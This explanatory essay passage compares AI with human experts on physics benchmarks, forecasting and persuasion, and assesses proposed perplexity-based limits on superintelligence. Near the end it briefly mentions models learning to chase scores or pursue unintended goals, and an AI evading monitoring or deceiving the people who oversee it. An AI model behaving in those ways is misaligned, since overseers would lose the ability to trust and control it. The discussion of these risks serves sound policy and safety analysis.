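At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The specialists corrected these, and Astra's answers turned out to be right in every case.

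Suppose an answer key has five mistakes in 50 problems. A perfect solver would score 90%, while one that made the same mistakes as the experts who wrote it would score 100%. Errors in the key therefore matter most for the best systems. Checking the answers that disagree with the key helps, but it can't reveal mistakes that the experts and the AI share. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found faulty evaluations and concluded that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score.

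Astra's one remaining failure was a problem in which it had to find an equation that produces a given curve. Whoever wrote the problem started with the equation, so they knew more than any solver could. This failure is therefore weak evidence of a gap between Astra and people.

It is also unclear which human level Astra passed. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so Astra almost certainly outperforms any one person on the whole set. But on each problem, Astra is compared with a specialist who had often solved a very similar one before, and some of the specialists had used AI. A group of specialists could match Astra's total by dividing up the work. The test also covers only calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, which they have not tried to measure, current AI agents are poor at choosing interesting problems or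 switching to a simpler one when they get stuck.

### Whether people are already near the limit of some tasks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where human weaknesses leave machines plenty of room to do better. They think forecasting and persuasion involve so much unavoidable chance that trained people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

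**Forecasting** does have a limit of this kind. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 70% has an average score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and no other forecast does better on average. But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with a secret poll might know the result almost for certain and score close to 0. An AI system that can read far more than any team of people might therefore have a better limit than they do.

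It is hard to check how close people are to the limit. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the limit for predicting the results of AI experiments by running 24 of the experiments nine more times each and measuring how much the results varied. They found that the best models had closed about half the gap between a simple rule, which predicts the same score as last time, and the limit that chance imposes. Elections cannot be rerun, so the main way to show that forecasters are not at their limit is to predict more accurately than they do.

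In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still led the best AI model on its benchmark, with an average score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. The result is too old to show who is ahead now. AI catching up would still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would be wrong only if AI became clearly better than the best humans.

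**Persuasion** is a harder case for them. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid to do research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

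| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes in opinion are measured against people who chatted about something unrelated to politics. In the first experiment, the AI moved opinion about 1.5 times as far as the elite debaters did, so the debaters can't have been near the limit of the task. None of the 275 people in the two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

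The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. At 5 bits per word, the debaters wrote about 3 bits per second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, so the human ceiling in this task depends heavily on the rules. The tie doesn't show that both were at the limit for short, slow messages, since a better AI might still win. A team of people who shared the research and writing might also do better than one debater, but the experiments did not test teams.

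Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly defend their exact prediction by pointing out that changing one's mind about a policy isn't the same as acting against one's own interests. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Donors give up money, but many are glad to do so, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. The canvassers might also have done better face to face. Still, the broader claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion looks wrong, at least for text conversations.

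### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

How to compare AI with people has become a policy issue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) becomes "relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. The proposed limits would be based on a measure called perplexity and other tests.

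Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next, those tokens carry 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise, an average of 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2² = 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no person or model could reach that on real text, because some of it is unpredictable.

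OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, equivalent to a fall from 1.4 to 1.1 bits per token. OpenAI measured these values on its own computer code, so they can't be compared with estimates for ordinary English such as Shannon's.

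People are poor at predicting the next token in a text. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token. In the other, they judged how likely one token was compared with another, since no one could give a probability for every token in a model's vocabulary. In both, people did worse than even small models such as the smallest version of GPT-3. A rule that AI must not predict text better than people would therefore have banned models that were far less capable than people at most other things. The participants also had little practice, so the experiments didn't find the human ceiling. Researchers can use perplexity to track how models improve, but it has no sensible threshold for when AI becomes smarter than people.

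Kaplan responded on 4 December with a different objection, that perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

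| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi likewise notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

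Kaplan also argues that perplexity would be easy to game once companies had to stay within a limit. For example, a developer could leave the kind of text the test uses out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended goals.

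Comparing different companies' figures is difficult too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If a passage contains 400 bits of surprise for each of two models, the one that splits it into 200 tokens averages 2 bits per token, and the one that splits it into 250 averages 1.6. Dividing by the length of the original text would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use. Microsoft could report a figure directly comparable to OpenAI's, 0.819, because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies' models divide text the same way.

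Pachocki and Kaplan measure different kinds of ability. Pachocki is interested in what a model could do once developers find ways to draw out its abilities, and he argues that better prediction has repeatedly led to abilities nobody had planned. That is a good reason to monitor perplexity as a warning sign, although models have improved in many other ways at the same time. Kaplan is interested in what the finished system can do. His objection is stronger when it comes to setting a limit, because people have to control the finished system and not just its pretraining.

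Altman and Brockman's limit requires a scale that includes both people and AI, continues above the best human performance, and has meaningful distances between scores. Neither measure provides such a scale. Benchmarks can include people, but they often have a maximum score or an answer key written by people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki hasn't proposed a specific first limit or a date for one.

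Keeping people in control may not require a general scale. Kaplan's alternatives include testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and placing outside auditors inside companies. For these purposes, the relevant human level is that of the people who monitor the system, with the tools and time they have. If an AI can deceive them, it doesn't matter that an ideally trained brain might have noticed.
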